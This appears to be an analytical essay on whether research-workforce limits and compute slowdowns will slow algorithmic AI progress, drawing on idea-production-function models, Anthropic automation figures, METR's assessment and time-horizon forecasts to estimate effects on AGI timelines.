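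The wider economy has depended on such temporary gains for decades. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from rising education, better use of people and resources, and a larger share of people doing research, all of which have limits. AI research depends even more on temporary gains, because its workforce has grown much faster than the population.

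### A few people may produce most advances

If a small number of exceptional researchers make most of the important discoveries, total headcount is a poor measure of research input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one.

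The gap between individuals could be much wider than sixfold. If λ is 1, the top employee is worth six median ones. If λ is 0.5, six times faster progress takes 36 times the research input, so the top employee is worth 36 median ones. These estimates are guesses by eight people about something no company has tried, but it is easy to believe that researchers vary widely in ability.

Suppose a company has 50 top researchers, each worth 36 ordinary ones, and 950 ordinary researchers. Its research input equals that of 2,750 ordinary researchers. If it doubles the number of ordinary researchers, headcount almost doubles but research input rises by only 35%.

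If a few exceptional researchers produce most advances, the argument that a hiring slowdown would sharply slow progress is weaker. Suppose the number of such researchers grew only 1.2x a year while algorithms improved 3x a year. If that growth fell to 1.1x, algorithmic progress would eventually fall to about 1.8x a year. The earlier calculation, which assumed that growth in total staff fell from 1.8x to 1.1x, gave 1.2x. However, a company that has already hired most of the exceptional researchers may struggle to increase their number by even 10% a year. On this view, the slowdown should therefore start earlier but be milder.

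### Pay can attract people from other fields

AI companies can pay far more than most employers. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in one quarter, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). This works out to $107,000 per worker each month, or almost $1.3 million a year, averaged over all employees, including those outside research. That should attract many physicists, mathematicians and financial analysts, so the pool of potential researchers is probably much larger than the number of people with doctorates in machine learning.

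Changes in AI research may also make it easier for people from other fields to contribute. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgment over technical expertise in a particular field. A good experimental physicist might then become useful without first spending years on machine learning.

Extra spending adds fewer researchers once companies are competing for the same people, because pay rises. If spending on researchers triples but pay doubles, the number of researchers rises by only 50%. A company that measured its research effort by its budget would therefore overestimate how much that effort had grown.

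At Anthropic's average cost per employee, a workforce of 160,000 would cost about $205 billion a year, twice what customers currently spend on frontier AI. If that spending keeps tripling each year, AI companies could afford such a workforce by the end of the decade. If growth slows sharply, they might stop hiring for lack of money while many qualified people are still available.

### Experiments may matter more than headcount

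Researchers can propose many more ideas than they can test, and testing uses experiment compute, the computing power developers set aside for trying out research ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume the extreme case in their main model, where experiment compute is the only research input. In that model, running out of researchers would not slow algorithmic progress, but slower growth in computing power would slow it proportionally.

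They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable, but chose it partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. The Stockfish estimate offers some support, since it measured research input by the number of tests rather than the number of programmers. But chess developers can test every change quickly and reliably, so they may need less judgment than AI researchers about which experiments to run.

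Company records are unlikely to settle the question, because AI companies have increased staff and computing power at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Erdil and colleagues found the same problem in the US productivity data. A better test would be a company whose computing power kept growing for several years while its research staff did not, or the reverse.

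In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let both inputs count:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth rate of experiment compute + α × growth rate of researchers]

The weight α is the share of research input that comes from people. It runs from 0, where only experiments matter, to 1, where only headcount does.

The table assumes that experiment compute has been growing 3x a year and the number of researchers 1.8x a year, and that together they produced algorithmic progress of 3x a year. It shows the long-run rate of algorithmic progress after growth in the number of researchers falls to 10% a year. The last column also cuts growth in experiment compute to 1.56x a year, the rate in Todd's low case for chip supply.

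| Weight on researchers (α) | Only hiring slows | Hiring and compute both slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0x | 1.6x |
| 0.25 | 2.6x | 1.5x |
| 0.5 | 2.2x | 1.4x |
| 0.75 | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 1 | 1.2x | 1.2x |

If people and experiments matter equally, a shortage of researchers alone would reduce progress, measured on a log scale, by about 30%, and slower growth in both inputs would reduce it by about two thirds. The relative weight of people and experiments matters a lot if only hiring slows, but much less if growth in computing power also slows, as forecasts for chips and electricity suggest it might. The formula assumes that the weights stay fixed however scarce either input becomes, and that only people do the researchers' work.

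## Whether AI can replace researchers

AI companies could get past a shortage of researchers by having AI do the research. A company could run copies of an AI researcher on every chip it can spare, so its research labour would grow with its computing power instead of with the number of qualified people. By late 2026 AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but AI agents still did poorly on open-ended projects they had to carry out alone. To replace the growth that hiring has supplied, AI's contribution would have to keep rising by about 1.6x a year, so a single jump in productivity would not be enough.

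### Labour that grows with computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write an AI company's total research labour as

L = H + A · K_run / c

Here H is the number of human researchers, K_run is the compute used to run AI researchers, c is the number of units of compute each AI researcher needs at today's efficiency, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1.

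Suppose a company employs 1,000 people and can run 1,000 AI researchers that are just as good. Over the next year, it uses 2.5 times as much compute to run them, and better algorithms cut the compute each one needs to a third. It can then run 7,500 AI researchers. If its human staff grew at OpenAI's old rate of 1.8x a year, it would have 1,800 people. The AI researchers also increase their own supply by finding better algorithms, which further reduce the compute each one needs.

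The equation assumes that an AI researcher can do everything a human one can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption and divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI supplies more labour for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI can take over tasks that needed people. Because each task makes the others more valuable, extra copies of the same AI help less and less, and the tasks left to people limit progress until AI can do them too.

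An AI that could fully replace researchers would still have to test its ideas. A new optimiser may look promising on paper but bring no improvement in practice, and the only way to find out is to train models with and without it. These tests use chips no matter how capable the person or AI that designed them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as one of four possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, the compute that runs AI researchers, and training compute. Three of the four are computing power, so a company that shifts chips to AI researchers has fewer left for experiments.

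### A ceiling on research output

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with a constant-elasticity formula. Applied to research, it is

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight *a* sets the importance of compute. The exponent ρ determines how easily labour and compute replace each other. If ρ is above 0, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a shortage of either caps output.

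To find the ceiling, take ρ = −0.2 and *a* = 0.5, and keep K at 1. As labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and drops out of the formula. What remains is

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32

An unlimited number of perfect researchers would therefore speed up research 32-fold and no more. Other values of ρ give very different ceilings.

| ρ | Output with 10x labour | With 100x | With 1,000x | With unlimited labour |
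|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 3.0x | 7.7x | 18x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | No limit |

The ceiling varies enormously with ρ, but with ten times today's labour, output is between 2.3x and 3.2x today's for every ρ from −0.5 to 0. The disagreement over ρ therefore matters much more for forecasts of explosive progress than for whether AI can make up for a few years of missing recruits. The ceiling also depends on the weight *a*. At ρ = −0.2, it is about 6x if *a* is 0.7 and about 410x if *a* is 0.3. For any given ρ and *a*, the ceiling rises in proportion to experiment compute.

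According to Forethought, estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 1.8x and about 100x. Epoch AI used a figure for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that faster software progress would soon be limited by a shortage of compute. That value gives a ceiling of about 6x.

### Doubts about a tight limit

Forethought argues that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could raise the ratio of research labour to compute a thousandfold or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker limits. A factory that doubles its workforce without adding machines gains little at first, but its managers eventually reorganise the work to suit the new mix. AI researchers that think quickly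 might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

The economic data also measures only the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. A better researcher can get more from each unit of compute by picking more promising ideas, learning more from small experiments and stopping failing runs early, and a washing-machine factory has no close equivalent to this.

A company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these take the same share of the company's compute however efficient its algorithms become. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen, yet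 algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a very strict limit but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because part of the measured improvement came from older algorithms that gain more in larger runs, and that part needed no new experiments.

Another argument, from Forethought, is that a ρ below about −0.3 would set the ceiling implausibly low, because even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make algorithms improve ten times faster. Forethought estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, based on thinking through what abundant researchers could do and on talking to people in the field. Nobody has been able to test this estimate, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could reply that the ceiling is in fact low.

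Even so, Forethought puts the chance of a full "software intelligence explosion" at only 10% to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. Making up for a drop in hiring would take a far smaller gain.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how well compute substitutes for researchers at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. If they are complements, the ratio should have changed less.

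Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

| What counts as the second input | Estimate of σ | Equivalent ρ | Ceiling when compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | None |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest training run | −0.10 | Undefined | Extra labour adds nothing |

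The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that compute and researchers are perfect complements. The two versions give different results because the price of a unit of compute fell relative to researchers' pay, while frontier models grew so much that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than pay.

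The data are not good enough to show which version is right. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu did not observe. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimates of σ would still hold. But the number of frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so by assuming a constant ratio they also assumed that this number never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff figures also include employees who are not researchers.

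Whether AI that fully replaces researchers can make algorithmic progress accelerate on fixed hardware depends partly on whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. It also depends on λ/β, which in the idea production function compares the benefit of extra research effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If compute and labour are substitutes, progress can accelerate whenever λ/β is above 1. The estimates for software fell on both sides of 1, with 0.83 for the chess program and 1.4 for computer vision. In the middle case, where ρ is 0 and labour has half the weight, λ/β has to exceed 2. If compute and labour are complements, acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

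### Faster coding and faster research

Most of AI's help so far has been with programming. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the researcher can finish 100/55, or about 1.8, times as many projects. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many. The part of a job that has not become faster limits how much faster the whole job can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

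At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The example assumes that every project needs the same amount of code as before, but researchers may switch to projects that need more. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the amount of code per project were fixed and coding had been half the work, code output could at most have doubled, however fast the coding became. So either researchers are doing work they used to skip, or much of the new code is less valuable.

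Kwa's main model gives coding half the weight and sets ρ, which measures how well coding substitutes for other work, to 0. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. The productivity gain stays between about 2.6x and 3.1x for a wide range of values of ρ. It would be smaller if some of the extra code were just longer code for the same functions. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task. Correcting for that would cut the code gain from 8x to 4.4x and the productivity gain to about 2x. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x.

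Research output also depends on compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up the company's research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace, they would need to be 3.5 times as productive.

Research is also limited by work that cannot be done in parallel, the subject of a 2026 report by Epoch AI. Suppose a project requires four experiments of five days each, and each result is needed to design the next experiment. A thousand AI researchers can pursue a thousand such projects at once, but none will finish in under 20 days. Faster thinking shortens only the gaps between experiments. The constant-elasticity formula leaves out this delay, so it may overstate how much faster research can go even when ρ is close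 to 0. Smaller or shorter experiments would reduce the delay if their results still hold in large runs.

### How much of Anthropic's research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research AI does. Its staff drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 378 types, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how each type was carried out, and a separate copy of Claude graded how far AI had automated it. The grades follow a scale from Epoch AI, which had rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5.

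| Level of automation | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI works with no human involvement | 0% |
| AI leads and people supervise | 26% |
| AI collaborates, leads or does more | Over 90% |

The share of tasks that AI leads had been below 1% in February. This is very fast growth, but an AI model produced the grades, and the share of tasks is not the share of value. Deciding which idea deserves a large training run, for example, may matter more than hundreds of other tasks.

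Anthropic also reported that safety work received 6% of its research compute between July 13 and 20. Accounts differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-led work, while 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives it as safety's share within AI-led work. If EconoTimes is right, AI led about a quarter of the work but used only about an eighth of the compute, which would suggest that people still ran most of the expensive experiments. Neither figure shows how compute was split between running AI researchers and testing ideas, which is needed to estimate ρ.

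### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

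Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's capability index, which METR could also track for unreleased models.

| Version of the calculation | Growth in AECI since October 2025, relative to before |
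|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Other developers' models included in the fit | 1.4x |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so the second row is a better guide to the real uncertainty. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive.

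Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the assessment most relevant to whether experiments will limit AI researchers.

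METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. This fits the earlier suggestion that Anthropic was scaling up RL at the time. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

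Experiment compute may also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles output, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% puts AI's share at 44%.

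This explanation holds only if experiment compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. Anthropic's total spending on computing has recently grown about 4x a year, close to its average since 2023, so it does not show such a speedup. Research could still have taken a growing share of the total, but only Anthropic's internal accounts would show whether it did.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

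Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Training compute accounts for part of progress and did not speed up, so algorithms had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much AI contributed. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

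The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the productivity gain has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is 10x, meaning the productivity of a researcher who does everything ten times faster, including reading and thinking. Such a researcher is worth more than ten colleagues working at normal speed.

Cotra's range is higher than Kwa's 3.5x mainly because Kwa does not count the contribution of growing training runs separately. That contribution may be small at Anthropic. If algorithms already supplied four fifths of Anthropic's progress, as the comparison between recent Claude models and GPT-4 suggested, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the total rate of progress. Squaring 2.25 gives about 5x.

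In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about the same amount. In a more informative interview, a researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them with AI's help.

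### Tests of complete research projects

METR's assessment concerns people working with AI. When agents have to work alone, the results are much worse.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an AI agent with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, then asked the original paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

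Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work and had already answered the same question in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. NeurIPS rejects most human submissions as well. The more useful finding is that the agents could write the code and run the experiments but still did not produce research that an expert would accept.

Ordinary benchmarks tend to miss AI's weakness in research judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 and nearly the maximum fifteen months later. A computer can score this test by checking whether the numbers match, but an expert has to judge whether a question was worth asking and whether the experiments answered it.

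These results are compatible with METR's, because AI that codes very quickly but chooses experiments badly can double a company's pace if its staff choose the experiments. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### How good AI researchers would have to be

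AI can offset a slowdown in workforce growth without fully replacing researchers. Suppose the number of researchers had been growing 1.8x a year and can now grow only 10% a year. To keep research labour on its old path, AI has to multiply each researcher's productivity by 1.8/1.1 ≈ 1.64 every year. This holds for any value of ρ as long as experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate, because AI only has to supply the labour that new recruits would have supplied.

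The table's last column shows how much of the work AI would have to take over to achieve this, assuming people still did the rest at their old speed and spent no time on AI's part.

| Years after hiring slows | Productivity per researcher, relative to the start | Share of research work AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6x | 39% |
| 2 | 2.7x | 63% |
| 3 | 4.4x | 77% |
| 5 | 12x | 91% |
| 10 | 138x | 99.3% |

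An AI assistant that stopped improving would only postpone the slowdown. At Kwa's figure of 2.5x, it would replace a little under two years of hiring, and at Cotra's 10x, less than five. To postpone the slowdown further, AI would have to do more than nine tenths of research, and the last tenth probably includes the judgement that agents lacked in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

On current trends, AI might be able to replace researchers before hiring has to slow. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation rests on a few months of data that Claude graded, and AI presumably took over the easiest tasks first. Still, most forecasts of a hiring limit put it in 2028 or later, which leaves some room for delay.

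Replacing researchers with AI would be much harder if growth in computing power slowed as well. If experiment compute grew 1.56x a year, the rate in Todd's low case for chip supply, instead of 3x, AI would have to make up for missing experiments as well as missing people. With equal weights and ρ at 0, researchers would have to become about 3.1 times as productive every year, or 310 times as productive after five years. With ρ at −0.2, the five-year figure is about 660x. With ρ at −0.5, no amount of AI labour would be enough, because by the fifth year even unlimited researchers would produce a fifth less than the old trend required.

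## How much slower progress would become, and what that does to AGI dates

If training compute grew only as fast as in Todd's low case for chip supply, two years' worth of AI progress would take between three and six years, depending on how much algorithmic progress also slowed. The effect on AGI dates depends mostly on how far AI has come by then. A chip shortage in 2029 would hardly change the dates of forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. If AGI needs many more tenfold increases in effective compute, the same shortage could delay it by several years or even decades.

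### Stretching two years of progress

At Todd's 12x a year, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. At other rates, the same gain takes

years = ln(144) / ln(growth in compute × algorithmic progress)

In the low case, a shortage of lithography machines limits growth in computing power to 1.56x a year. If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, effective compute grows 4.68x a year and takes 3.2 years to rise 144-fold.

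Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need computing power for experiments. On a log scale, compute growth of 1.56x a year is 32% of growth of 4x a year. If algorithmic progress also falls to 32% of its old pace, it drops from 3x to 1.4x a year. Effective compute then grows 2.2x a year, and progress that would have taken two years at the old pace takes 6.2 years.

In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd gives three to five years if compute slows, and five to seven if the research workforce also grows much more slowly. Both calculations fall inside those ranges. The top of the first range, five years, corresponds to algorithms improving 1.7x a year, which is already a large slowdown.

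| Growth in compute per year after the slowdown | Two years of progress take, if algorithms stay at 3x | If algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x, the recent rate for chip sales | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.79x, if lithography expands faster | 3.0 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.56x, Todd's low case | 3.2 years | 6.2 years |
| 1.4x, if spending stops growing | 3.5 years | 8.2 years |

The last column depends on the starting rate of compute growth and how far it falls, not on how fast algorithms have been improving. OpenAI's training compute grew about 3x a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. With a starting rate of 3x instead of 4x, two years of progress would take 4.9 years in the low case.

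These are long-run figures, and the slowdown would start more gently because experiment compute would still be rising. Suppose β is 1 and λ is 0.79 in the idea production function, so that fourfold growth in experiments produces threefold algorithmic progress. After compute growth drops to 1.56x, algorithmic progress takes almost two years to slow by half on a log scale. The first two years' worth of progress takes about five years, and the next two years' worth takes about six.

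A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* reached a similar view for a different reason. The commenter argued that progress lags computing power because developers need time to learn how to run much larger training runs. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter would expect progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

The size of the largest training run is a poor early warning of slower AI progress. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed a fall in training compute growth from 5x a year to between 2.5x and 3x, and thought a run of 10^29 FLOP was likely by 2030. Reaching that size from GPT-6 Astra would require growth of about 3x a year. The largest known runs have since grown more slowly than that, yet AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2025. Companies' total computing power kept growing quickly, and they used it for reinforcement learning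 and experiments.

### A forecast from computing power alone

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker built a more formal version of this argument in November 2025. Their model predicts the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research, and that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research computing. In the long run, this gives

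growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Compute counts twice inside the brackets because it makes training runs larger (the 1) and is also used to run experiments that improve algorithms (λ/β). If γ, λ and β stay constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

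They estimate γ at about 0.45, which means ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. At Todd's growth rate of 12x a year, the time horizon would double every 7.4 months, which is close to the seven months METR measured between 2019 and 2025.

The model leaves out both human and AI researchers. An appendix adds human staff, with two thirds of the weight in research, and assumes that staff numbers keep growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff had been growing much more slowly than compute and so had contributed less of the growth. Leaving out AI researchers matters more, because the paper's forecasts are meant to hold only until AI can speed up its own development without more computing power, if it ever can.

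To test whether γ is constant, they used two families of downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on log scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

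Across 30 data points, a single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906). The lines levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of data to model size varied between models. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949.

That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it tests only one part of the theory, because models with identical algorithms cannot show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. The paper does not treat the evidence as decisive, partly because some of the levelling off remained after the correction. A bending curve fits slightly better (R² of 0.972) and implies that each extra step of compute adds less than the one before.

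"Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns" bases its forecast on OpenAI's plans for computing spending up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. The paper projects that AI will succeed at one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. It projects that an 80% success rate on those tasks will come seven years later than on the old trend.

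Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. Suppose progress falls to 40% of its old pace at the end of 2028. A milestone due at the end of 2029 would arrive a year and a half late, and one due at the end of 2032 would arrive six years late. With the bending curve, the delays are longer still, and the date when AI can complete one-week tasks with 50% success slips by seven years instead of two.

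### How the forecast has held up

Time horizons have grown faster than the model forecast. According to Todd, they have doubled about every four months since 2024, and by September 2026 the best AI systems could handle tasks of over 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. At that pace, AI will reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) at 50% success in late 2027 and at 80% in the second half of 2028. The first date is more than five years earlier than the model forecast, and both are before compute growth was expected to slow.

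Other forecasts from around then were also too cautious. The Planned Obsolescence post *hurtling through 2026* reports that the blog's mid-January forecast of the 50% time horizon for 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March.

Faster growth in compute does not explain the difference. In the model, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would require compute growth to rise from 4x to about 11x a year, but OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Something held constant in the model must therefore have changed. The most likely cause is RL, which made AI models much better at long tasks for a given amount of compute. If so, part of the acceleration was a one-off gain, and the doubling time may lengthen again even before chips run short.

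The table shows how much the pace of progress over the next two years matters. It starts from three hours at 80% success in September 2026. In the last column, progress slows at the start of 2029 to 32% of its previous pace, as in Todd's low case with algorithmic progress slowing in proportion.

| Doubling time until the end of 2028 | Time horizon at the end of 2028 | One-year tasks if the pace holds | One-year tasks if progress slows in 2029 |
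|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 320 hours | Late 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| 7 months | About 44 hours | Early 2032 | Early 2039 |

The same slowdown costs two years in the first row and nearly seven in the second.

Spending plans have also grown since the forecast. If higher spending postpones the slowdown by a year, and progress then falls to 40% of its old pace, every later milestone would arrive a year and a half earlier, because the extra year at full speed would replace two and a half years at the slower pace.

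Time horizons also vary widely by type of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check at around 20 times METR's figure. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a half to a third of METR's figure. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress. A one-month time horizon on METR's tasks therefore does not mean that AI can do a month of ordinary office work.

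### Repeating this decade by 2050

Vladimir Nesov's projection in *Slowdown After 2028* covers only the computing power of the largest training systems. Nesov estimates that this grows 3.55x a year, or about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4x a year, the rate once spending stops growing, another 2,000-fold increase takes

ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years,

which leads to about 2050. A commenter preferred 1.56x, with chip output growing 1.3x a year and chips improving 1.2x. That brings the date forward to 2045.

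Neither calculation includes better algorithms. If algorithms improved 3x a year throughout, effective compute would repeat its 2022–2028 growth in about ten years, by 2038. The 2050 date applies to AI progress as a whole only if algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does.

One of Nesov's two further reasons for pessimism in 2025 was a shortage of text. A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP with a very sparse mixture-of-experts design might need 1,400 trillion tokens, which would mean repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times. In experiments, text lost much of its value after about five repetitions.

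The other was doubt that RL creates new abilities. In one set of experiments, RL-trained models did better than their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts (between 8 and 400, depending on the benchmark). RL might therefore only make a model more reliable at what it could already do.

Progress since then is strong evidence against the second doubt. Todd notes that in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important mathematics problems, many of which had been open for decades. Base models from 2025 seem very unlikely to have found those proofs in a few hundred attempts. Larger pretraining runs may have helped, so the results do not isolate the effect of RL, but they make a low ceiling on current methods much less plausible. The spending arithmetic still holds if AI revenue is lower than expected.

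### A model that includes AI research

In the AI Futures Project's timeline model, computing power and human research labour follow separate trends, and both grow more slowly in later years. AI adds research labour as it improves, which speeds up algorithmic progress and improves AI further. Whether AGI arrives early therefore depends on AI's help increasing before growth in the other inputs slows; otherwise, the wait can be long. The AI Futures Project attributes part of the forecast's long tail of late dates to slower growth in compute and labour.

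The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group described a simple way to estimate when it will arrive. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-writes the forecasts, estimated that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require a *u* of 20. *u* − 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

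The full model can also use time horizons or AI companies' revenue to set the level of capability that an automated coder requires. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, though each result depended on one person's guesses about the parameters.

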